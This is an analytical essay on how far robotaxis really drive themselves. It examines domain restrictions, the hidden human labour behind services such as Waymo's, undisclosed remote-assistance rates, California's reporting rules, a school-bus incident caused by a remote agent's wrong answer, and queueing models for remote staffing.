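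Real miles are harder to sort into easy and hard, and a company may not know in advance which are which. Freeway miles are usually uneventful, but on some the car meets a row of cones at 65 miles per hour. When Waymo left the freeways, it gave up many easy miles along with the few difficult ones, so its rates of failure or remote help per mile could get better or worse without any change in the software. The figures from before and after November 2026 would cover different roads.

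### The case for restrictions

A restricted domain is not a sign of failure, because engineers limit most machines to conditions they have tested. A company that kept its cars out of floods from the start would deserve credit. The freeway pauses also worked as intended. Waymo and the DMV removed freeways from the domain before anyone was hurt on them, while the rest of the service carried on. Closed freeway lanes do not refute Waymo's claim, which Potter repeats, that within its domain its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury.

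Human drivers have limits too. Many avoid snow or will not drive at night, and some places ban learners from motorways. People also drive into floods and through roadworks. Demanding that a car go everywhere in all conditions would be unfair, since few people do.

But people do tend to cope better with situations just outside their experience. Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he saw a police car swerving with its lights on, slowed down and stayed behind it. A licence covers so many roads partly because most drivers can do something similar. A driving system may lack that ability even if its record on familiar roads is far better than Hogan's, and that record will not show that the ability is missing.

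Claims and forecasts are misleading when they omit the restriction on where the car can drive. In late November 2026, Waymo carried passengers without a driver on surface streets in parts of 15 American metropolitan areas. "Waymo's cars drive themselves in 15 cities" would be acceptable in conversation, but it leaves out the limit to surface streets, so a traveller who relied on it to estimate the time to the airport could have missed a flight.

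## Human work done before the trip and around it

Before a company can add a city to its cars' domain, people have to map the streets, test the cars there and set up a depot. Once the service opens, other people do the work around each trip. Companies publish little about what all this costs, but we can say how each kind of work grows with the service.

Some of it is a one-time cost, because engineers write a piece of software once and every car can use it. Surveying streets is a cost per city, and cleaning is a cost per ride or per mile. Dividing the total by the miles driven gives:

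human work per mile = (one-time work ÷ total miles) + (work per city ÷ miles per city) + work per mile

As the fleet drives more, the one-time part shrinks towards zero. The city part shrinks only if each city gets busier, so expanding into small cities can increase it. The last part stays the same however large the service becomes, unless someone finds a way to do the work with less labour. One-time work can delay a launch by years, but only the other two kinds limit growth afterwards.

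### Maps and hand-written rules

With a detailed map, the software has less to work out from its sensors while driving. But streets change, so people have to keep correcting the map for as long as the service runs, which is an ongoing cost in each city.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) repeats the usual contrast between Waymo, which maps each city in detail, and Tesla, which wants software that can drive the same way anywhere. It also notes that Waymo now calls its technology "generalizable". Both descriptions of Waymo can be true if the same software runs everywhere and each city needs a new map. Tesla's unsupervised service is also still limited to certain areas, which suggests that maps are not the only thing restricting where a service can operate.

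Engineers also write some driving rules by hand, even for systems that learn most of their behaviour from data. *DriveFoundry*, a November 2026 paper from the car maker Xiaomi, describes an example at Levels 2 and 3 in which a learned model proposes several manoeuvres, a separate rule-based module removes any that are not feasible, and the system ranks the rest. Writing such rules is mostly one-time work, though a country with different traffic laws may need new ones.

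### Labelling what the sensors record

Most driving systems learn to recognise a cyclist from many examples in which a person has already marked the cyclist. Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, studied this labelling work in 2018, soon after the car industry's demand for it had jumped. Labellers took still frames from traffic videos and either drew a box around each object or assigned every pixel to a category. The pixel method could take up to two hours per image. At two hours each, a million images would take two million hours, or a year's work for about a thousand people.

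Car companies sent much of this work to freelancers on online platforms. Schmidt found that hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans joined in 2018 and made up 75 per cent of the workforce on some new platforms. He could not confirm which car makers used which platforms, because the platforms had signed strict secrecy agreements.

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, give prices from about the same time. A fully labelled image cost a few dollars, boxes cost less than ten cents, and sorting an image into a category cost a cent or two. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a field study of two annotation centres, reports that up to 1,500 people worked on each of the bigger projects.

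Software now does more of the labelling, but people still do some of it. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (May 2026), Chen, Khaitan and Djuric still called the work "a manual, costly, and complex bottleneck". At Aurora, where they work, professional labellers adjust three-dimensional boxes that software has drafted. To improve the drafts, the researchers asked general-purpose AI models to identify each vehicle's make, model and generation and supply its factory dimensions. On 3,821 vehicles, the best model's average error in length was about 26 centimetres, compared with 30 for a simpler method that used the correct vehicle type and typical dimensions. Where other objects hid much of a vehicle, the AI's figures could be better than the labellers' first attempt.

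Xiaomi's engineers also use AI to draft labels and experts to correct them, and choose cases where the driving model has failed. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a driving model whose training labels came from an automatic process with no human supervision. Those labels describe manoeuvres and the reasoning behind them, so they are not evidence that Aurora could stop using people to check its boxes.

A finished label can help train the software for every car in the fleet. Labelling is therefore the human work that comes closest to being done only once, although new places and strange events keep requiring more of it.

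### People who train, check or imitate the system

Research on hidden labour covers much more than cars, but *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry* describes car companies as among the largest clients for small paid data tasks. Tubaro and colleagues did fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018, using interviews and a questionnaire that 908 platform workers completed. They sort the work by what a person contributes. Trainers produce or label examples before the system runs, verifiers check its output afterwards, and imitators do work that the customer believes the software is doing.

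A worker's role can change as a product develops. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months before they wrote the program. They later said that the software got 80 per cent right, people corrected the other 20 per cent, and an operator approved every reply before it went out. A customer who saw only the replies could not have told how much of the work was automatic.

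In driving, the labellers are trainers. The company heads Schmidt interviewed expected a bigger market for verifiers, who would judge decisions the software had made in traffic. A remote driver would be an imitator if the passenger believed the car was driving itself.

Remote assistance is harder to classify. Tubaro and colleagues note that when people correct errors as they happen, checking the machine's work becomes hard to distinguish from imitating the machine. The same person may also help train the system, since Motional told the senator in its letter that the path plans its remote staff review can become training data.

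Tubaro and colleagues argue that AI will always need this labour, because each new use requires new examples and somebody has to check the results. Casilli repeats the argument in an interview with Arets, in *The myth of automation*. The 2026 evidence from Aurora and Xiaomi partly supports it, since both companies still use people after years of software improvements.

Permanent labelling work need not limit growth. Suppose a company employs 500 labellers when it has 3,000 cars and still employs 500 when it has 30,000. If each car drives as far as before, the labelling cost per mile falls by 90%. The research explains who does the work and why companies keep buying it, but not how much help a car needs on the road.

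### How long a new city takes

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes much the same routine for each city. The company compares its cars' driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. It tests the software on the road and in simulation, then removes the human specialist from behind the wheel. Employees generally ride first, then selected members of the public, then anyone with the app. Waymo claimed in November 2025 that local peculiarities were "becoming fewer with every city" but gave no figures.

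The best measure would be the time from the start of mapping to the first paid ride. According to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, this can take "just a matter of months", but much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Outsiders cannot tell whether this time has shortened without knowing when mapping began in each city.

Waymo's public dates do allow a check on the last stages.

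| City | Driverless runs began | First public riders | Open to anyone with the app | Weeks from first riders to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | After 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 23 |
| San Antonio | After 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 33 |
| San Diego | Summer 2026 | Start of September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 |
| Tampa | Summer 2026 | Start of September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 |

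The wait between the first riders and general access fell sharply. A larger supply of cars may explain this more than faster testing does, because a company with few cars in a city has to ration rides.

The time between driverless runs and public rides may also have become shorter. It was at most 14 weeks in Dallas. In San Diego and Tampa it was at most about two months, since CleanTechnica's *Waymo Hits Summer Break With Coast To Coast Expansion* (2026) reported on 8 July that driverless runs there had not yet begun. These are upper limits, so the real difference could be small.

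Preparation as a whole still takes months. Electrek mentions a few months of testing in Atlanta before the app opened to the public, and in Waymo's February 2026 announcement Orlando's mayor said the city had worked with the company for "several months". On 3 November 2025, *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities* (Korosec, 2025) reported plans for San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit. Public rides began about ten months later in San Diego and Las Vegas, but had not begun in Detroit by late November 2026.

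But a company can prepare several cities at once. Waymo opened in four cities on 24 February and in three at the start of September. The number of test drivers, engineers and cars it can spread across cities probably limits its growth more than the months needed to prepare each city.

Testing also continues after service opens in a city. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. After the freeway faults that November, it brought back safety drivers for its freeway tests. A new model or a serious fault can therefore require more of the human work that seemed finished in a city.

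### Depots, open doors and stuck cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time. McNamara's letter says that their number "pales in comparison" to the local jobs, which include test drivers, mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. The letter is only a rough guide to the size of this workforce, since it mentions "hundreds" of local job opportunities and "thousands" of jobs across the country. The cost of building depots depends on the number of cities, but the work of cleaning, charging and repairing cars grows with rides and miles.

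Some of this work is unpleasant. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces and worse on the back seats of the cars.

Gig workers do some of the jobs on the street. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car cannot continue until somebody shuts it (Euronews, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, 2026). Gioino's *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (2026) describes a DoorDash courier in Atlanta who was offered $6.25 for accepting the job and another $5 for closing the door. In Los Angeles, workers using Honk, an app for tow-truck operators, reported earning up to $24 for a door and up to $80 for a tow. Some spent as long as an hour looking for the car.

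Waymo told reporters that door problems were "not too common", and 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars* quotes a joint statement with DoorDash that calls them a "rare event". Neither statement includes a rate. If one ride in a thousand left a door open (an invented figure), Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would lead to 500 callouts. At the Atlanta price, these would cost about $5,600 a week, or roughly a cent per ride. The total would rise with the number of rides, but at that rate it would hardly slow the service's growth. The cost may also disappear, because The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* reports that future Waymo vehicles could close their own doors.

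Motional may send field staff when remote help cannot get a car moving. Tesla wrote in its letter that letting remote staff move a car avoids waiting for "a first responder or Tesla field representative" to recover it by hand. When a police officer or firefighter recovers the car, the public pays for their time.

Emergency crews also need to learn how driverless cars behave. Waymo says it works with safety officials in new cities so that they understand its technology. The amount of training needed depends mainly on the number of cities, while the time crews spend on incidents grows with the miles driven.

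### Which work counts against autonomy

Reist takes the depot work as evidence of the "true superficiality" of Waymo's claim to be autonomous. When Brooks asks who the humans behind Waymo's service are, he also includes the gig workers who close doors.

The usual reply is that taxis with human drivers also need roads, mechanics and cleaners. Aurora makes the same argument about remote assistance, which Interiano compares to the advice dispatchers already give human truck drivers.

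The reply is right about roads and mechanics, but it leaves out the small jobs a taxi driver does between fares. A driver shuts the door, wipes the seat and takes the car to be refuelled, and nobody counts these as separate jobs. Without a driver, the company has to pay someone else to do them. This affects whether a robotaxi is cheaper than a taxi, but it does not mean the software cannot drive.

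A fairer test is to ask whether, if the human work stopped today, the car would fail where a competent human driver would have coped. Under this test, roads and electricity do not count as help, because a human driver needs them too. Most past training does not count either. People do not say that a driver needs help because an instructor once taught them, and software trained on labelled images can keep driving after the labelling stops.

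| Work | How the cost grows | Likely result if it stopped today |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and their upkeep | Per city, recurring | Driving gets worse as the streets change |
| Labelling and hand-written rules | Mostly one-time | Little change at first, but improvement slows |
| Testing with safety drivers | Per city and per vehicle model | No change where the service is already open and the software stays the same |
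| Charging and repairs | Per mile | Cars stop, as human-driven cars would |
| Cleaning | Per ride | Cars keep driving but get dirty |
| Closing doors | Per ride, on a small share of rides | Some cars stay where they are |
| Recovering stuck cars | Per mile | Some cars block the road |
| Training emergency crews | Per city | Ordinary trips carry on, but incidents may take longer to clear |

The last column is a judgement, since companies do not stop the work to see what would happen. By this test, map upkeep is the most important work done away from the road. A person can drive through a rebuilt junction without waiting for a new map, and a system that cannot do so depends on the people who update the map. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Waymo's cars depend on them.

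Testing is a separate case because a claim that a car is autonomous includes a claim about how reliably it drives. A car might drive just as well in a city where nobody had tested it, but the company would have little evidence that it did.

A door left open is a borderline case. The car stops where a driver would have got out and shut the door, but closing doors is not part of the driving task. Needing someone to shut it is consistent with a claim that the car drives itself, but not with a claim that the service runs without people. If a car stops because its software cannot work out how to get past an obstacle, and a person could have got past, the software has clearly failed at driving. Companies usually try to solve that problem remotely before they send anyone.

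## How often people help the cars from afar

Companies have described in some detail how a driverless car sends a request for help to a remote worker, but they have published very little about how often this happens. Outsiders have to estimate the amount of help from staffing figures, old admissions and reports that regulators collect for other purposes.

### From request to answer

Waymo's software sends a request for help when it encounters something ambiguous. According to McNamara's letter, it may do so even when it could confidently continue without help. The system then finds a free agent certified for that type of question. Agents wait in a pool, and their next request can come from any car in the fleet.

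Information takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and about 250 if the agent is abroad. Some questions need only a yes or no, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and by then the software has usually solved the problem itself.

If the answer arrives in time, the software checks it against current sensor data before deciding whether to use it. McNamara points to a 2024 video in which an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make room, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. The agent then returns to the pool.

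A team based entirely in the United States handles more serious events, including collisions, dealings with police and towing. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The student reported minor injuries.

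Waymo also has a tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour and a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its staff more power. Requests for help can come from the car or a passenger, and software assigns each one to an operator. The operator can send the car advice, change its path or give it direct commands, such as to move a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems or go to a different destination. As a last resort, the operator can drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Steakley writes that an operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its software grants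 access.

A poor connection matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. If advice comes late, the car waits or finds its own way, but a person steering from a delayed picture is reacting to a road that has already changed. McNamara says Waymo does not use remote driving because of this sensitivity to delay. Tesla's speed limit reduces the danger, since a car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.1 metres in a quarter of a second.

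### Five numbers worth asking for

How often people help can be measured in several ways, and a company can truthfully report whichever result sounds best, so a reader should ask for five numbers.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Times the software asks for help, divided by miles driven | Cautious software asks more often |
| Share that a person answers | Requests that a person answers before the car solves the problem, out of all requests | Slow staff make it look better, because the car has longer to find its own way |
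| Share that changes the plan | Requests after which the car does something it would not otherwise have done, out of all requests | Only the company can tell what the car would have done |
| Seconds per request | Working time a person spends on each answered request | It leaves out the time the car spends waiting |
| Vehicles per helper | Cars on the road, divided by remote staff on duty | A company may include parked cars |

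Three of these combine into the amount of human work per mile:

helper seconds per mile = requests per mile × share that a person answers × seconds per answered request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car asks for help every 5 miles, a person answers one request in five, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The car then gets 30 seconds of help every 25 miles, or 1.2 seconds per mile. At an average of 15 miles per hour, it would need 18 seconds of help per hour, so one person could in theory support 200 cars, provided that no two needed help at once. The company could accurately say either that its cars ask for help every 5 miles or that each of its staff can support 200 cars.

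A low request rate can mean that a car is failing to notice when it needs help. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) argues that many robotaxi incidents happen for this reason. It also warns that counting requests can make the cars less safe if it pressures engineers to reduce them. Two companies' cars have driven into wet concrete, and a mistake like that doesn't raise the request rate if the car never asks for help. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the record of crashes, blockages and traffic violations.

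### Seven companies, no rates

Senator Edward J. Markey asked each of the seven companies 14 questions in February 2026. One was how often remote sessions occurred, per mile or per trip, and what proportion changed the car's driving plan. His office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to say how often their staff step in.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | What it offered on frequency | Where the staff are | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
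|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | It "varies" | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure |
| May Mobility | No | Nothing, since the figures "could be misleading" | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | The mix of requests, but no rate | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | Nothing | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Nothing | Texas and California | No figure |
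| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Requests per mile have fallen | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | No | Nothing | United States | At worst 333 |

Motional's answer doesn't give enough information to work out how often its cars receive remote help. In 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 only about 6 per cent were. If the cars got better at passing obstacles and the number of other requests stayed the same, total requests fell by almost 90 per cent. The percentages are also consistent with obstacle requests staying the same while other requests grew enormously. The first explanation is much more likely, because Motional says its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

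The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives much of its attention to where Waymo's staff work and how long signals take to reach them. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and have Philippine rather than American driving licences, and no other company uses staff abroad. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. For companies whose staff only advise the cars, the lack of figures on how often they help matters more than the delays. Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely, did not provide figures for either the frequency of help or the delays.

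The companies might have refused to disclose their rates even if those rates were low, since companies keep many harmless figures private and a number taken out of context can lead to bad press. Still, a company whose cars needed far less help than its rivals' would have had a good reason to publish its rate, and none did.

### Why Waymo calls the number immaterial

McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance" of Waymo's driving system. He argued that the software requests help in some situations it could handle alone, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. He also argued that requests do not grow in proportion to miles, because better software has "materially reduced" the rate.

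The first two are good reasons not to judge Waymo by its raw request count, but they don't justify withholding the other figures. The senator had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, a figure that would exclude the requests McNamara considers unimportant. The obvious way for Waymo to show that the rate is falling would be to publish it for each year.

McNamara also claimed confidentiality, writing that disclosure would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. This may well be true, but it sits awkwardly with his argument that the public would learn little from the figures. Both claims can hold only if the figures valuable to competitors are the more detailed ones, such as the share of requests that changes the plan, and readers would want those most.

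May Mobility objected, more convincingly, that companies do not measure remote help in a standard way, so their numbers are not comparable. A regulator could fix that by defining the terms.

### The most help that 70 people could give

Only Waymo's letter disclosed how many remote staff were on duty. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents working at any given time, including the team for serious events. Its 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. These figures are enough to calculate the most help the agents could have given.

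Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week (70 × 168). The cars drove 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each agent-hour. If they averaged 15 miles per hour, an assumption that allows for traffic lights and congestion, they spent about 267,000 hours a week on the road, and agents' time came to at most 4.4 per cent of driving time. The maximum would be 2.9 per cent at an average of 10 miles per hour and 5.9 per cent at 20.

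On average, Waymo had about 23 cars on the road for every agent on duty, and together those 23 cars drove 340 miles in the city each hour. A staff of that size could not have been secretly steering all the cars by remote control.

The ceiling is a much weaker guide to how often people helped, because it allows about 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile and a short answer takes very little of that.

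| Agent's time per answered request | Most answers that 70 agents could give |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | About one per mile |
| 30 seconds | One every 2.8 miles |
| 1 minute | One every 5.7 miles |
| 5 minutes | One every 28 miles |

The true numbers must be lower, because the calculation assumes that every agent spends every second of the shift helping cars drive, while some of their time goes on cabin checks, telephone calls and waiting for the next request. But the ceiling leaves out the field staff who recover cars and the time that cars spend waiting for an answer. It is also an average over the whole week and every city, so the share of driving time with human help could have been well above 4.4 per cent in a difficult neighbourhood on a busy evening.

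Hubbard's figure of 161,824 helped stops in California between July and September 2026 gives the nearest thing to a public rate. The cars drove roughly 33 million miles there in those months, or about 200 miles per helped stop. At the February staffing level, agents would have had around 35 minutes for each stop. Either they spent most of their time waiting or on other tasks, or the count leaves out a lot of help, such as answers to cars that were still moving. The staffing and stop figures come from different months and places, so the 35 minutes is only a rough guide, but it is too long for rounding to explain. One helped stop every 200 miles is best read as a minimum for how often people help.

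### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, which has closed, is the only American operator whose chief executive has given a figure for remote help. In November 2023 the New York Times, citing people familiar with the company's operations, reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) reports his claim that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time on average in difficult city traffic. He added that the newspaper's figure counted how often the cars started a remote session. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes him as saying that in many of those sessions the car solved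 the problem "before the human even looks at things".

The headlines of both pages therefore go further than Vogt did, since he confirmed that the cars requested help every few miles, not that they required or relied on it. His two figures are consistent with each other. At 15 miles per hour, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover 4 to 5 miles, and 2 to 4 per cent of that time is roughly 20 to 50 seconds, a plausible length for a session.

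Remote staff were only some of the 1.5 workers per vehicle. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports Cruise's own figure of one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. The rest of the operations staff presumably did work that any fleet needs, such as cleaning, charging and repairs.

These figures are not enough to conclude that Waymo's cars in 2026 needed much less help than Cruise's did in 2023. Cruise's 2 to 4 per cent is the help its cars actually received, whereas Waymo's 4.4 per cent is the most its agents could have supplied. The staffing ratios are also hard to compare, because Waymo had 43 vehicles per agent counting parked cars and about 23 without them, and it is unclear whether Cruise's ratio counted parked cars. Waymo's cars probably came to need less help, since their request rate fell, but nobody outside the company can say how much less.

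Vogt also wrote, in a passage quoted by Teslarati, that the rate was already so low that there was no "huge cost benefit" in reducing it much further, especially as human review was useful in some situations. This is a reasonable position, and it means that a steady rate of remote help may reflect the engineers' decision to work on something else rather than a failure to make progress.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was much more pessimistic. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he proposed a third category, "remotely-assisted driving", between cars that drive themselves and cars with a human driver who supervises. He called it "basically just driver assist" with the assistant outside the car. The category is useful, but the comparison goes too far. A driver with an assistance system has to watch the road all the time, while even on Vogt's figures a Cruise car had no remote help for at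 least 96 per cent of the time. Marcus had a stronger point when he complained that regulators had not demanded data on remote help, so nobody could tell how much it contributed to the companies' results. He wrote that Waymo was probably better than Cruise, but by how much was "anybody's guess". More than two years later, the seven letters to Markey left that question open.

### What California counts instead

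Companies with permits to test their cars in California used to have to report every disengagement, meaning each time a car's autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed or safety required it. Usually a test driver took over. A reader could easily mistake the disengagement figures for a rate of remote help.

Remote assistance does not appear in those reports, for two reasons. First, the car stays in autonomous mode while it receives advice, so a request for help does not count as a disengagement. Second, the reports covered only testing. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies with permits for commercial service did not have to file them. A company could therefore have reported no disengagements even if the cars in its paid service often requested help.

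The state abolished the reports in April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with precautionary and routine interventions. That criticism is fair, because a careful test driver who takes over early records more interventions than a careless one who waits.

The new rules require companies to report total miles, system failures in which a test driver had to take over, and, during testing only, hard braking. They also introduce a count of "vehicle immobilizations". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines one as a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stuck, what people tried before they moved it, and whether it blocked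 an emergency vehicle.

The immobilisation count is a better measure of the trouble that stuck cars cause, but it leaves out successful remote assistance. A car that stops in a lane counts as immobilised if a remote operator has to drive it out, but not if it receives a suggested path and drives off. Tesla's last resort, remote driving, would therefore be counted if the company ran driverless cars in California, while Waymo's usual help would not. A company can lower its count by replacing remote driving with advice, even if its cars get stuck just as often.

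Applicants for a driverless permit must describe to the California DMV what triggers a request for remote help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. They must also train their remote staff, who need a valid driving licence. The DMV has told the Assembly's committee that a foreign licence is enough. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial services applies the same staffing requirements to fleets that carry paying passengers. But the required description does not include the number of requests per mile, which is the rate Markey asked for, so a regulator who reads the whole application may still not learn it.

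### A wrong answer about a school bus

A single answer from a remote helper can decide whether a driverless car breaks the law, so readers need to know more than how often people help. On 12 January 2026, just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus on a road like this one.

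NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

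The software correctly stopped the car, identified the other vehicle as a possible school bus, and sent a sensible question to a person. That person's advice then led the car to break the law.

All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. His office reasonably treats this case as evidence against those assurances, but also asks whether a slow connection or the agent's lack of an American licence was to blame. Either explanation seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan, where signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel each way between agent and car, and the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026.

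A more likely problem is that the software has little basis for rejecting some kinds of advice. It can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it requests help to determine whether the signals are active, its own evidence is not good enough to tell, so it cannot easily check the answer. The car could stay stopped until the software had enough evidence, but then there would be little point in requesting help.

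One case does not show that remote help makes the cars worse overall. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody has published how often agents correctly told a car to stay where it was. The case also does not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by the time Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since looked into another, from 25 March 2026. The number of these passes that involved a remote agent is not public.

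The case suggests asking for a sixth number, how often the staff are wrong. Waymo must have some idea, because McNamara writes that it scores agents on correctness as well as speed, and immediately withdraws their certification when they make a mistake.

### Is the person advising or driving?

Koopman describes a similar mistake in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo that a traffic light was green when it was red. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously injured. Koopman argues that if a person decides to enter a junction against a red light, we would normally call that person the driver. He asks, "If the remote assistant was not driving, what exactly were they doing?" He would probably use the word "driving" for all remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle.

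The companies reply that the software remains the driver throughout because it can ignore the advice. Interiano points to an industry consortium's 2023 code of best practice, which Aurora helped write and which distinguishes remote assistance from control of the vehicle. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote operations against that code, and McNamara reports that the operations met the code's definition of assistance. The audit is decent evidence that Waymo's staff do not steer, but it cannot settle the argument with Koopman, who objects to the definition itself.

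His broadest test counts too many people as drivers. He suggests that anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is in some sense a driver, but that would include a passenger who tells a human driver that the light has changed. We do not call the passenger a driver, because we expect the person at the wheel to look at the light too.

But the comparison with a passenger also shows a weakness in the industry's case. A human driver who takes a passenger's word for the colour of a light is neglecting part of a driver's job. When a robotaxi sends a remote agent a question about a light or a school bus, it is relying, as the company designed it to, on the agent to look and judge for it for a few seconds.

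California's rules do not resolve this. They count recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and they define a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. Taken literally, that definition could include the agent in Michigan. But the rules also define a remote assistant as someone who gives "information or advice" to a car that has met a situation it cannot manage, which describes the agent at least as well. The DMV aligned both definitions with SAE International's after the industry complained about its earlier draft.

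How best to describe the help depends on what the person does. Someone who suggests a path that the car can check with its own sensors is giving advice, but someone who tells the car what colour a light is has taken over the visual part of driving, while the software does the rest. Koopman describes a spectrum of roles and does not want assistants to take the blame for every crash. "No remote drivers" may therefore be true of Waymo in the sense that nobody steers the cars remotely, but it does not mean that the software makes every judgement on which safety depends.

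## What the remote help costs and what happens when it runs short

One remote worker can look after many cars because each car needs help only now and then. This makes remote help cheap on an ordinary day but leaves a company with far fewer helpers than cars when many cars get stuck at once, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of helpers at work follows from a simple rule, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

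busy helpers = requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Those requests keep an average of about 8 helpers busy. If each car asks every five minutes instead, there are 12,000 requests an hour, and the average rises to 100.

A company needs more helpers than the average workload requires, because requests come irregularly. If the cars get into trouble independently of one another, the company can use the standard queueing formula to work out how many more. In the first example, with 9 helpers, about three requests in four would arrive when everyone was busy. With 14 helpers, nearly 70 per cent more than the average workload requires, only about one in twenty would. In the second example, reaching the same one in twenty takes about 118 helpers, which is 18 per cent more than the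 average workload requires. A big fleet needs fewer spare helpers per car because independent requests even out in large numbers.

That advantage disappears if the requests arrive together. Suppose all 1,000 cars request help within the same minute. Fourteen helpers can answer 28 requests a minute, so the last car waits about 36 minutes. Answering them all within a minute would take 500 helpers. The 1,000 requests add only about 4 per cent to the day's usual 24,000, so the daily average would look almost normal.

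A lasting disturbance is worse. Suppose each car now stops and needs help after every five minutes of driving, and there are still 14 helpers. They release 28 cars a minute and each drives for five minutes, so only about 140 cars are moving at any moment. The other 860 are stopped, typically for half an hour at a time.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) modelled requests for help that arrive in large batches. Each batch comes from a single car, which sends simulations of several possible futures to many helpers at once, but they note that the same analysis fits disasters. They treat the queue like a reservoir that fills suddenly and then drains, and choose the staffing level from the chance that it overflows. In their model, the number of helpers grows in proportion to the size of the batches, so averaging doesn't reduce the number of helpers a bigger operation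 needs per request. They still found remote centres much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

### One helper for 3, 20 or 40 cars

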